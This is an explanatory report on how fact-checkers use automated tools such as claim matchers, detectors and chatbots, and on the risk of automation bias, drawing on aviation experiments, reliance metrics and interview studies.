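# Fact-checkers' reliance on automated tools and the risk of automation bias

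## What is automation bias, and which automated tools do fact-checkers use?

Fact-checkers test public claims against evidence and publish a verdict on whether each claim is true, false or something in between. They work in specialist organisations, such as Full Fact in Britain and PolitiFact in the United States, and in teams inside newsrooms. Far more claims circulate than they have time to check, and developers have built software to help with nearly every part of the job.

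Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits described it in the 1990s. A fact-checker shows it when, for example, she calls a video genuine because a detector labelled it genuine, although she had noticed that the shadows fell the wrong way. Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, pointed out that publishing incorrect fact-checks could seriously damage an organisation's reputation, and that its work depends on readers' trust to have any effect.

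### From a claim to a published verdict

Fact-checking practice differs between organisations, but the sequence of steps is fairly stable. For *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues interviewed four fact-checkers, two editors and two data scientists at Full Fact and a mainstream British news organisation in late 2021. One of the fact-checkers had just checked a claim made on a television show that 90% of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated, when the real figure was about 36%.

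Someone first had to decide that the statement was worth a day's work. At both organisations, colleagues make this decision in conversation, starting with the morning's news round. One editor said they consider a claim's spread, its severity and the risk of amplification, where a published check draws attention to a claim few people had seen. The case for checking the hospital statistic was that it had gone out on national television and people had repeated it many times. Its potential for harm was lower, since the presenters were using a wrong number to support sound advice to get vaccinated. Claim-ranking software is meant to help at this stage by scoring sentences on how much they seem to merit a check and listing them in order. ClaimBuster, which Nakov and colleagues describe as the first such system, learned from hand-labelled examples to sort sentences into three groups: those with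 no factual content, unimportant factual claims, and claims worth checking. During one general election, Full Fact used a language model to label the parties' claims as numerical claims, predictions, personal beliefs and so on, so its checkers could go straight to the ones they could test.

The next step is to find out whether anybody has already checked the claim. In the hospital case, the checker remembered because they had recently written about the subject. Claim-matching software automates this step by linking a new claim to one already fact-checked.

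Checkers next gather evidence, the step where the interviews showed the widest differences in method. Full Fact generally assembles documents and turns to experts when a claim is broad or the topic unfamiliar. The news organisation went to experts by default, and to several if possible, to protect its reputation for impartiality. One checker said that even within a known topic there were too many sources to sift, and wished for a tool that would list what to look at. A search assistant does roughly this by retrieving documents, ranking them and extracting the passages that bear on the claim. If it provides only search results and quoted passages, with no reasoning, verdict or confidence score, it gives evidence-only assistance. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that generates answers, summaries and explanations. It returns a finished answer in prose,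 so the checker sees a conclusion either alongside the evidence for it or before.

Fact-checkers use separate tools for pictures and video. Reverse image search, offered by TinEye and Google among others, finds earlier appearances of a picture, and the checker can open those pages to see whether the photograph shows a different event from the one claimed. A synthetic-media detector gives a score or label estimating whether a person or a program has generated or altered the file, but the checker often has little evidence to inspect for that result.

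The last step is to reach a verdict based on the evidence. In the hospital case, the checker thought the number "substantially misleading", although the point it supported was right. Nakov and colleagues judged that software could already check some simple claims, such as that global electricity demand grew by 3% in 2017, by looking up official statistics. Many claims are harder to label because they are only partly correct, or are correct but misleading without context. Full Fact interviewed fact-checkers from 24 organisations for a 2020 report, and most did not expect tools that automate this step to come into use in the foreseeable future.

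Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, read the introductions of 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking and recorded what each system was for. Of these papers, 22% described systems meant to automate the whole process with no person involved, and 18% described systems meant to help professional or citizen journalists write their checks. Among the papers that sought to replace fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification (attaching a label to a claim), and only 31% included any retrieval of evidence. This is an odd match for fact-checkers' work, which is mostly evidence and explanation. LLM-based agents have since brought a version of full automation within reach, in which an agent plans its own steps, calls search engines and other tools, and drafts the complete check, including the verdict, for a person to review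 before publication.

### Errors of commission and omission

Each of these tools can lead a fact-checker into two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, such as accepting a false match or repeating a chatbot's mistaken summary of a court ruling. An omission error is missing something because the tool did not flag it. For example, a ranking tool may place a dangerous health claim 400th on the list, where nobody sees it, or a detector may miss a cloned voice, so the newsroom takes the recording as real. Omission errors are hard to count outside a laboratory because they often leave no trace, whereas a commission error leaves a published mistake that somebody may later notice.

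Both terms come from research on cockpits. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, used "automation bias" for the errors that follow when people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The clearest measurements appear in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the same years. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft. They kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed action and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

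The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was in front of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet they did better than the unaided group over the full 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68, because the aid helped on the 88 events where it worked as intended.

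Professional pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system reported an engine fire that did not exist. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them before the flight of five other indicators of fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared. Both results matter for fact-checking because much of the evidence there consists of professionals' accounts of their own habits, which can be wrong even when they are sincere.

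In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew either alone or in pairs, and the pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the students flying alone. Telling students to verify every directive made no measurable difference, and neither did printing the word "Verify" beside each one. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not change omission errors.

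It is unclear how far these results carry over to a newsroom. Students in the experiments had an infallible gauge on the same screen as the aid, so they were plainly wrong to follow the aid when the two disagreed. A fact-checker weighing a detector's score against a witness's word has no such gauge, and may have good reasons to follow an output that turns out to be wrong. But the students could read the gauge in a second, whereas checking a chatbot's claim about a statistical release may take an afternoon, so fact-checkers are presumably more tempted to skip the check.

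### Using a tool too much or too little

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance misuse and neglect disuse. They traced disuse largely to false alarms. When the event an alarm is meant to detect is rare, even a decent alarm produces mostly false alarms, and operators learn to ignore it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives an example of each problem. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

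Researchers now mostly use the term "reliance". Over-reliance is accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. Where possible, researchers measure it against how the person performs without the tool. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. These terms describe what people do, and automation bias is one possible cause. A novice may over-rely simply because she has no view of her own to compare with the tool's output.

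In Lee and See's formulation, "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Attitudes influence intentions, and intentions influence actions, but other factors also affect each step, such as workload, confidence in one's own skill, or the effort of switching the system on. A fact-checker on deadline may rely on a tool she distrusts, or never find time to open one she trusts. The students in Skitka's study underrated their automated aid, estimating that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time, yet they still made errors by following it.

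In a more recent experiment on AI advice, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on the system again correlated only loosely with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425). Self-report accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A survey in which fact-checkers call themselves sceptical of AI is therefore rather weak evidence of how they use it on deadline, though it is good evidence of their attitude.

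### How researchers measure reliance

Agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the tool's, is the easiest measure to count. Two other common measures are the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer for the tool's, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards the tool's answer on a numerical scale. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) classes these as measures of how people rely on a system, which don't show whether they should have. If a person switches to the tool's answer nine times in ten, for example, whether they were right to do so depends on whether the tool was correct those nine times.

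So cases have to be split by whether the tool was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised participants' overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so the higher scores are not clear evidence of better judgement. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within what chance could produce.

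Even the split leaves an ambiguity. Suppose a checker and a tool both call a true claim false. The tool may have talked her out of the right answer, or she may have held the wrong one from the start. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, resolve this by asking for a judgement before the advice appears. The person decides, sees the tool's output, and decides again. They then set aside every case in which the first judgement and the advice agreed, and compute two ratios from the rest:

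- **Relative AI reliance** = initially wrong judgements corrected after right advice ÷ all initially wrong judgements that met right advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** = initially right judgements kept after wrong advice ÷ all initially right judgements that met wrong advice.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A score below 1 on the first indicates under-reliance, and a score below 1 on the second indicates over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues tested the method on 200 crowdworkers who classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. They deliberately gave participants an even mix of right and wrong advice. When the advice came without explanations, participants followed right advice in only 30% of the cases where they needed it and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. Under-reliance was the larger problem in that group, which shows that people do not always defer to advice.

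An invented example shows how the measures relate to each other. A tool gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 claims. Working alone, a fact-checker is right on 60 of those 80 and 14 of the other 20, or 74 in total. With the tool, she is right on 76 of the 80 and 8 of the 20, or 84 in total. If her solo answers are treated as her first judgements, and she never changes her mind when the tool agrees with her, the 100 claims divide as follows.

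| First judgement | Tool's advice | Final judgement | Claims | Label from the final answer alone | Label using the first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate | Set aside |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 | Appropriate | Corrected by the tool |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Appropriate | Kept against the tool |
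| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Set aside |

Her relative AI reliance is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and her relative self-reliance is 8 out of 14, or 57%. If only final answers are counted, she over-relied on the tool for 12 of its 20 mistakes. If her first judgements are also counted, she switched from a right answer to the tool's wrong one on six of those 12 claims and was already wrong on the other six. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten counted only final answers, ten used Schemmer's method, which includes first judgements, and two used a third method. Over-reliance rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the subjects were lay people or crowdworkers.

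With the tool, this checker gets ten more claims in a hundred right, but her accuracy on the claims the tool gets wrong falls from 70% to 40%. A net benefit and automation bias can coexist, as they did among Skitka's students. The pair even achieves complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone, since they get 84 claims right, compared with 74 for the checker alone and 80 for the tool alone. Schemmer and colleagues propose calling any such result appropriate reliance. For fact-checking, the stricter, case-by-case meaning is more informative, because the overall score doesn't show that the kind of error has changed. Alone, the checker makes 26 mistakes, and the tool is also wrong on six of those claims. With the tool, she makes 16 mistakes, and the tool is also wrong on 12 of those. An editor who used the same tool as a second opinion would see her error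 confirmed in three cases out of four.

The benefit also depends on the tool's accuracy. Suppose the checker was still right 95% of the time when the tool is right and 40% when it is wrong, but the tool's accuracy fell to 60 claims in 100. She would then judge 73 claims correctly with the tool and 73 without it. If the tool's accuracy fell further, she would do worse with it than without it. A newsroom that measured a gain on ordinary political claims could not assume the same gain for a breaking story in a language the tool handles badly.

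These ratios work for a detector or a verdict generator, where a checker can write down her own view first and someone can later establish the right answer. They work poorly for a chatbot if she consults it before forming a view, and they hardly apply to claim ranking, since nobody records a first judgement on claims they never saw. Skitka's design is still better for measuring omission errors, because it compares what people with and without the tool miss in the same material.

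## How do fact-checkers say they decide whether to trust a tool?

In interviews, fact-checkers gave much the same answer wherever they worked. They said they trust a tool's output as far as they can check it themselves and show readers how they checked it. The researchers did not count how often anyone followed a wrong output in any of the studies.

The most recent interviews, from mid-2025, are in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026). The interviewees' use of LLMs ranged from questioning a chatbot to building their own systems, including public chatbots that check claims for readers. They described LLMs as assistants in work that people lead. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) interviewed fewer people in more detail, asking each to explain their reasoning on a claim they had recently checked. *Mapping AI uses and perceptions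 in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe* (Cuartielles, 2026) and *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating* (Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén, 2024) each covered nearly all the established organisations in one region, while *From Trust to Truth* (Solopova, 2025) covered Germany and Ukraine.

| Study | Who took part | When | About the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bozkurt and colleagues | 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations working in 41 countries | May–September 2025 | All already used generative AI at work |
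| Solopova | Fact-checkers, AI developers, regulators and officials in Germany and Ukraine | Published March 2025 | Fact-checkers are only one of the groups |
| Warren and colleagues | 10 fact-checkers and investigative journalists on five continents | June–July 2024 | Volunteers who answered advertisements |
| Cuartielles | 20 people from 19 organisations in France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece | May–July 2024 | Employers nominated them |
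| Dierickx and colleagues | 17 people from four Nordic organisations | 14 in spring 2022, six in winter 2023–24 | The later interviews lasted 4 to 12 minutes |

Before ChatGPT, Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2022) interviewed Central European fact-checkers, who were sceptical about automating the whole process. Wolfe and Mitra (2024), in *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, interviewed 38 people at 29 organisations, who by then had particular uses in mind for generative AI, such as quality assurance in editing and trend analysis in investigations. A year or so later, some of Bozkurt's interviewees were running their own chatbots. Fact-checkers have kept roughly the same stated principle, that tools assist and people decide, while giving tools more of the work. Someone who holds that principle could hand over very little work or a great deal.

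### Tracing the source and repeating the check

Warren's interviewees all stressed that readers should be able to repeat a published check. One Polish fact-checker described telling readers which website to open, which database to use and which page to look at. The interviewees preferred primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics or the original video, and distrusted news reports because, as a Ukrainian journalist put it, the media add interpretation. Even a mediocre tool is useful to them if its output leads to a primary source, because they can show readers that source as evidence, but they can't publish an output without one.

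Chatbots often failed this test. Six of Warren's ten interviewees described bad experiences using them to find evidence. The research team at RBB, a public broadcaster in Berlin, told Solopova that GPT-based tools frequently made up source details such as page numbers. An expert interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) complained of arguments and web addresses invented only to support the verdict. Another found that AI systems offered a summary of the sources as if it were an argument for the verdict. The same people were often happier to give a chatbot a document and ask questions about it. A Polish director had built customised versions of ChatGPT to search large files, where the source is already on the checker's own computer.

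The standard defence is to open every link. An American journalist told Warren and colleagues that she would check that each source supported what the AI had attributed to it. This catches an invented page number, but it would not catch a problem that Ukrainian fact-checkers described to Solopova. They said chatbots often favour sources that confirm the user's hypothesis. Every link may then work and every quotation may be accurate, but the checker could still see only one side of the evidence because the chatbot left out other sources.

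Chatbots have improved a lot since these interviews, so they probably invent references less often now. That makes the advice to open every link harder to follow, because someone who has found nine good citations in a row has less reason to open the tenth.

A chatbot's check can be hard to repeat because the chatbot may answer the same question differently the second time. Bozkurt's interviewees listed the uncertainty of such probabilistic outputs among their persistent problems. Three of Warren's interviewees, in Poland, Nigeria and India, said that free, open tools let readers run the check themselves. This is a good reason to choose a tool, but it has little to do with accuracy. A newsroom that follows it could pass over a better detector because readers would have to pay for it.

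### What a percentage leaves out

Fact-checkers find it hard to convey a synthetic-media detector's percentage, such as "60–70% AI-generated", to readers, according to *Fact-checking*, a report on a conference in Dortmund (Fengler, 2026).

The meaning of a tool's score is often unclear. A score of 65% could mean that there is a 65% chance the file is synthetic, that about two-thirds of the file is synthetic, or only that the file scored 0.65 on some internal scale. Four of Warren's ten interviewees did not understand how tools arrive at these scores, and one asked what the difference between 65 and 74 was supposed to mean.

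Even when a tool's score is clearly defined, a checker can't judge from it alone how likely a video is to be synthetic. Suppose a detector flags 90% of synthetic videos and 10% of genuine ones (the figures are invented). A flagged video is 90% likely to be synthetic if half of the videos that reach the newsroom are synthetic, but only 50% likely if one in ten is. The developer can't build the right probability into the tool without knowing what share of each newsroom's videos is synthetic.

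The checker then has to turn the number into a verdict. Pablo Hernández of Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, told Cuartielles, "We cannot say that something is 80% or 90% false". Maldita.es prefers to explain how somebody may have used AI in a particular piece of disinformation. Detecting AI is also different from detecting falsehood, since a campaign may use AI to clean up the sound of a genuine speech, and a real photograph with a false caption should pass every detector.

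A claim-checking system that gives only a verdict has the same weakness, because fact-checkers publish the argument for a verdict as well as the verdict itself. One of Warren's interviewees thought that labelling claims true or false without an explanation would amount to censorship.

The fact-checkers said it would help if a tool gave reasons they could inspect. A Polish fact-checker said a score of 70% with no explanation would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome the same score if the tool explained that the data came from a scientist with a record of retracted papers. Another Polish fact-checker wanted timestamps and still frames so that she could show readers the second when the lip movements look wrong. Three interviewees wanted explanations that were easy to show readers, even if they did not reflect how the tool really worked. The American journalist worried that a tool might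 hallucinate its own methodology. I think her worry is right for an explanation nobody can check, but much less serious for one that points to a flaw visible on the screen.

Confidence scores still influence fact-checkers who doubt them. A fact-checker in India told Warren and colleagues that he had been about 50% sure an item was AI-generated, and that the tool's confidence score made him more sure. This may be reasonable, since a detector that is usually right should sway someone who is undecided. But several interviewees said they used detectors to "confirm" a suspicion, and five described running the same file through more than one tool.

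Whether several tools are safer than one depends on when the checker stops running them. Suppose a checker's hunch about a video is wrong, and she has three detectors that each err 20% of the time, independently. If she runs all three and goes with the majority, they will wrongly confirm her hunch about 10% of the time. If she stops as soon as one agrees with her, that rises to 49%. It is unclear from the interviews which of these fact-checkers do, and a checker might not know herself. Real detectors probably make some of the same errors, so their agreement would be less reassuring than in this example.

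### Language, stakes and deadlines

Fact-checkers often override a tool because they know a place or language that it handles badly. A Nigerian journalist told Warren and colleagues that most AI tools could not handle his accent, while an Argentine colleague praised a transcription tool that Argentines had built. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), a companion to Bozkurt's study based on the same interviews, a fact-checker working in Africa said that platforms' AI takes questions out of context because it is programmed in one part of the world and used everywhere. Such knowledge gives fact-checkers good grounds for rejecting an output, but those who need a tool because they lack that knowledge are less able to judge its output. VerificaRTVE, the fact-checking service of Spain's public broadcaster, values machine translation for analysing disinformation in foreign languages, but a checker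 who can't read the original would struggle to notice a mistranslation.

Fact-checkers also learn from experience how a tool tends to fail, but they differ on whether the main problem is missed fakes or false alarms. VoxUkraine, a Ukrainian organisation, told Solopova that its main problem was missed fakes, and that what the tools did flag was usually flagged correctly. Several Mediterranean organisations complained to Cuartielles about false alarms on synthetic images. Both accounts may be accurate for the tools and material concerned. VoxUkraine's experience is a reason to believe a warning and doubt a clean result, while the Mediterranean organisations' experience is a reason to doubt the warning.

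Trust also depends on the stakes. Warren's interviewees were relaxed about software that finds claims to check, and most had given little thought to how it worked. They were much more demanding about anything that affected the verdict. Being relaxed about claim-finding software makes sense for commission errors, since a bad suggestion takes a few seconds to discard, but less sense for omission errors.

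Deadlines encourage fact-checkers to rely on tools. 20 Minutes Fake Off in France, Público in Portugal and the news agency AFP told Cuartielles that they used AI mainly to save time on routine tasks. Newtral, in Spain, said it had cut the time spent detecting claims by about 72%. Such savings are plausible when a person can judge each suggestion at a glance, but they are harder to get from a chatbot's research. A Norwegian fact-checker told Dierickx and colleagues that going through the possible hallucinations and checking all the sources would create a lot of additional work. Since that work may take up all the time saved, a fact-checker who still saves a lot of time has probably not verified everything.

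Ukrainian fact-checkers added that tools do well on easy cases, which take people little effort anyway, and badly on the hard ones they want help with. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at Full Fact, gave a reason for this in a June 2025 article by Poynter, an American journalism institute. He had reviewed his organisation's past fact-checks and found that the vast majority involved "brand new information", which the checkers got by consulting experts and comparing sources. A fact-checker at WIRED similarly argues in the magazine's *AI Just Isn’t Right* that very little of what humanity knows is on the internet.

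### What organisations have written down

Many signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which sets standards for the field, have had to work out their own rules on AI. The network's code commits them to non-partisanship, transparency about sources and methods, and open corrections, and independent assessors review whether they comply. These commitments also apply to checks made with AI, but they don't specify what a checker should do with a detector's score. When Cuartielles interviewed Mediterranean organisations in mid-2024, most had received no ethical guidelines on AI from the IFCN or its European counterpart. Five had some internal guidance, mostly unpublished protocols. Irene Larraz of Newtral thought the lack of time and resources was more pressing than the lack of guidance.

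Some organisations rule out AI for particular tasks. The Danish organisation in the Nordic study does not allow staff to gather evidence with generative AI, though they use ChatGPT to translate long emails and polish their writing. Newtral and VerificaRTVE limit AI to gathering and monitoring, and their fact-checkers decide what is disinformation.

Regina Cazzamatta of LUT University made the broadest comparison of rules with what staff describe, using interviews with fact-checkers and the guidelines of 18 organisations. She presented the work in Dortmund in 2026. According to Fengler's report, the guidelines emphasise human oversight, accountability and transparency about the use of AI, and they often prohibit the automated production of content. The interviewees also insisted on human responsibility for everything published, and Cazzamatta found no fundamental discrepancy between "practice"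 and the guidelines.

"Practice" here means what people told an interviewer. Its match with the rules suggests that staff know the rules and agree with them, but staff who endorsed the rules and still broke them could give the same answers. The type of rule also matters. Making a named person responsible establishes who answers for a mistake, but may not prevent it. A ban on gathering evidence with a chatbot is cruder, but an editor can find out whether somebody broke it.

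### Do people stay in control?

Fact-checkers and their organisations often present human involvement as the answer to unreliable AI. A panel summary in the European Digital Media Observatory's *Part of the problem and part of the solution* describes human-in-the-loop approaches as needed to "guarantee the accuracy and reliability of the verdicts".

The interviews support the claim fairly well if control means that a person approves each verdict before publication. Public chatbots are an exception, since readers presumably get answers before any editor has seen them. But if control means that the tool has not swayed the person's judgement, interviews are a poor way to test it, as the simulator pilots' answers about the engine fire showed. A fact-checker whose chatbot has supplied sources that favour her hypothesis will accurately remember weighing the evidence and reaching her own conclusion,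 so her account will not reveal the chatbot's influence.

Many of the Nordic fact-checkers did not know whether the tools they used every day contained AI, so they could not have reported relying on it. They saw a tool's opacity as a reason to be cautious but not to stop using it, so they may rely on AI a good deal without mentioning it in interviews.

When fact-checkers use a tool may matter more than who signs off on the result. FactReview and Greece Fact Check, two Greek organisations, told Cuartielles that they use LLMs mainly to get preliminary and contextual information before a check begins. Check4Facts, also in Greece, runs a machine-learning tool after its staff have finished the conventional check, and sometimes finds sources they had not considered. All three can truthfully call the tool an assistant, but only the staff at Check4Facts form their own view before they see the output,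 which they would need to do to notice if it changed their minds. Solopova recommends workflows that keep AI tools from biasing fact-checkers, and running the tool last would be an easy one to try.

The samples are another reason for caution. Interviewees for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) had to work for an IFCN signatory and already use generative AI, and all the interviews were in English, according to its participant appendix. People willing to spend an hour discussing AI with a researcher have probably thought about its faults more than their colleagues have. In the Mediterranean study, employers chose who would speak, and the article names the interviewees and their organisations, which would make it hard to admit having published a chatbot's mistake. But Bozkurt and colleagues also left out fact-checkers who refuse to use generative AI, so under-reliance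 may be more common than their interviews suggest.

Published fact-checks offer a partial check on what fact-checkers report. *AI-Generated Misinformation* (Cazzamatta and Sarısakaloğlu, 2025) combined 13 expert interviews with an analysis of 136 verification articles from Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom. Such articles are better evidence than recollection of which methods fact-checkers show their readers, but poor evidence of how they did the research. Warren's interviewees acknowledged that a published explanation does not include every step of the research, which one called chaotic. If a chatbot suggested the line of inquiry and the checker then found a good primary source, the article would cite the source. Researchers can learn more about that process by watching people at work. *From Fact Checking to Content Moderation Inside a Newsroom* (2026) is an ethnographic study of 35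 fact-checkers and editors at one European institution, and other researchers have observed journalists using a video detector.

Defenders of the profession can fairly point out that fact-checkers doubt claims for a living and have rejected tools as well as complained about them. After several attempts, VoxUkraine could not identify a single task it was ready to delegate to an AI agent. Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, helped to develop a deepfake-detection tool over three or four years and still could not fully fit it into its routines. Six Mediterranean organisations judged popular detectors unreliable for synthetic images. These decisions had downsides for the organisations, so they are stronger evidence of scepticism than a general claim to be sceptical. Check4Facts and Público also saw a danger to fact-checkers themselves, warning Cuartielles that excessive reliance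 on AI could breed "professional laziness".

Most also have their work reviewed. At one Polish organisation, everyone on the team has to agree before an article is published. The American journalist recalled redoing the fact-check on one story about seven times as the drafts changed. Crowdworkers in a typical experiment have no editor, no reputation to lose and no readers checking their work, so they may well make more errors than a newsroom would. Experiments on accountability give some idea of how much such pressure helps.

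How much an editor's review adds depends on what the editor checks. Skitka's students made about as many errors in pairs as alone, but they shared a screen and a task, whereas an editor usually sees the draft later and has a different job. An editor who opens the sources can catch a misquoted report or an invented page number, but one who reads only the draft and the tool's summary relies on the same output as the checker. Neither can easily notice a source the search missed without searching again from the original claim. Warren's interviewees described their editorial process as robust, but the study does not record how often anyone repeats the search on deadline.

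## What goes wrong when software suggests which claims match or matter?

Claim matching and claim ranking happen before a fact-checker starts work on a claim. Fact-checkers can quickly discard wrong suggestions at this stage, so the larger risk is that the software leaves out an earlier fact-check or a harmful claim.

### How claim matching works

A matcher needs a store of earlier fact-checks, usually with each checked claim summarised in a sentence. An embedding model turns every summary into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a new post comes in, the model turns it into a vector too, and the software scores it against every fact-check in the store. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

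similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. The software keeps either every fact-check that scores above a chosen threshold, say 0.85, or the ten with the highest scores. Some systems add a filter. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) had an LLM read each post beside each retrieved fact-check and label the pair relevant or irrelevant. Finally, the software either shows the remaining fact-checks to a person or automatically attaches the old verdict to the new post.

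Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval*, tested how well software finds existing fact-checks for social media posts. They used 28,092 posts that professionals had linked to fact-checks, and the software searched a collection of 205,751 fact-checks. After translation into English, the best models ranked the right fact-check in the top ten for 83% of pairs originally in the same language and 56% of pairs in different languages. Embedding models have improved since, but software that reads only text still can't match some posts. In 13 of the 100 pairs the researchers examined by hand, the post made its claim only in combination with a picture or video.

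A filter can't recover a fact-check that the first search missed, and it can discard good matches. Vykopal and colleagues found that their LLMs traded off discarding relevant fact-checks against keeping irrelevant ones. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), a small open model, Qwen3 8B, removed 75% of irrelevant fact-checks when simply asked for an answer and 94% when told to reason first, averaged over 20 languages. Judging a filter requires measuring both kinds of error, because one that rejected everything would score 100% on this measure.

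### Why a close match can carry the wrong verdict

Two posts can share a subject and nearly all their words but need opposite verdicts. The examples below are invented.

| What changed | Earlier fact-check | New post | Right verdict on the new post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The vaccine contains a microchip": false | "The vaccine does not contain a microchip" | True |
| Date | "Unemployment has fallen for three months running", checked in March: true | The same sentence in September, after a rise in August | False |
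| Place | "Schools reopen on 18 January", checked in Bangladesh: true | The same sentence in Nepal, where schools reopen in February | False |
| Language | "The government spent a billion euros": true | "El gobierno gastó un billón de euros" | False, because *billón* means a million million |

Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, edited claims in the ways social media users do and measured how far the right fact-check fell in the ranking. Negating the claims lowered the score of an older model, sentence-T5-large, by 27 points on a 100-point scale, and that of a newer one, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, by about one. They counted a negated claim as still matching the original fact-check, which makes sense for a person looking for evidence because the same evidence settles both versions. But if the software also copies the verdict, the newer model is more dangerous, because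 it would more reliably attach "false" to posts that correct a falsehood.

Swapped names raise a similar problem. The researchers treated "According to a Harvard study" and "According to an Oxford study" as versions of one claim, which is reasonable if the fact-check is about the finding. But if fact-checkers established only that Harvard had published no such study, they haven't checked the Oxford version.

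Translation helps a matcher find fact-checks in other languages, but it can remove clues needed to tell two claims apart. Pikuliak and colleagues gave the example of a post announcing that educational institutions would reopen from January 18. The English translation didn't indicate which country the post was about, but the original was in Bengali, which pointed to Bangladesh. Still, translating everything into English raised the best result for pairs in different languages from 22% to 56%, so developers would be unwise to abandon it. A safer design would show the original text, date and country beside the match.

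People also disagree about what counts as a match. Vykopal's six annotators reached an agreement score of 0.60 before they began labelling, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One careful reviewer will therefore reject some suggestions that another would accept.

### Wrong matches and missed matches

Suppose 200 of 1,000 incoming posts repeat a claim that already has a fact-check (the figures are invented). The matching software suggests a fact-check for 200 posts, and 170 of those suggestions are right. The other 30 are for posts with no existing fact-check, and the software also misses 30 posts that do have one.

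| | Matcher suggests a fact-check | Matcher suggests nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact-check exists | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| No fact-check exists | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A careful reviewer who opens all 200 suggestions can reject the 30 wrong ones, raising precision (the share of suggestions that are right) from 85% to 100%. Recall (the share of existing fact-checks that the process finds) stays at 85%, because the 30 missed posts are among the 800 with no suggestion, and nothing on the reviewer's screen distinguishes them from the other 770.

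To estimate the misses, someone has to search by hand for existing fact-checks on a random sample of the 800 posts. A sample of 100 would turn up about four misses, suggesting about 30 in total, but with so few cases the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 80. A sample of 400 would narrow the range to about 20 to 40 but take up much of the time the matcher was supposed to save. The newsroom could get a better estimate from the same effort by sampling most heavily among posts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, as long as it also included some lower-scoring posts and weighted the results accordingly.

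The people doing this search would need a method other than the matcher, or they would repeat its mistakes. Memory helps a little, since Procter and colleagues found that fact-checkers are very likely to remember having checked a similar claim, and then consult their own or their colleagues' records. But they can't remember a check that another organisation published in a language they don't read, and a matcher is most useful for finding those checks.

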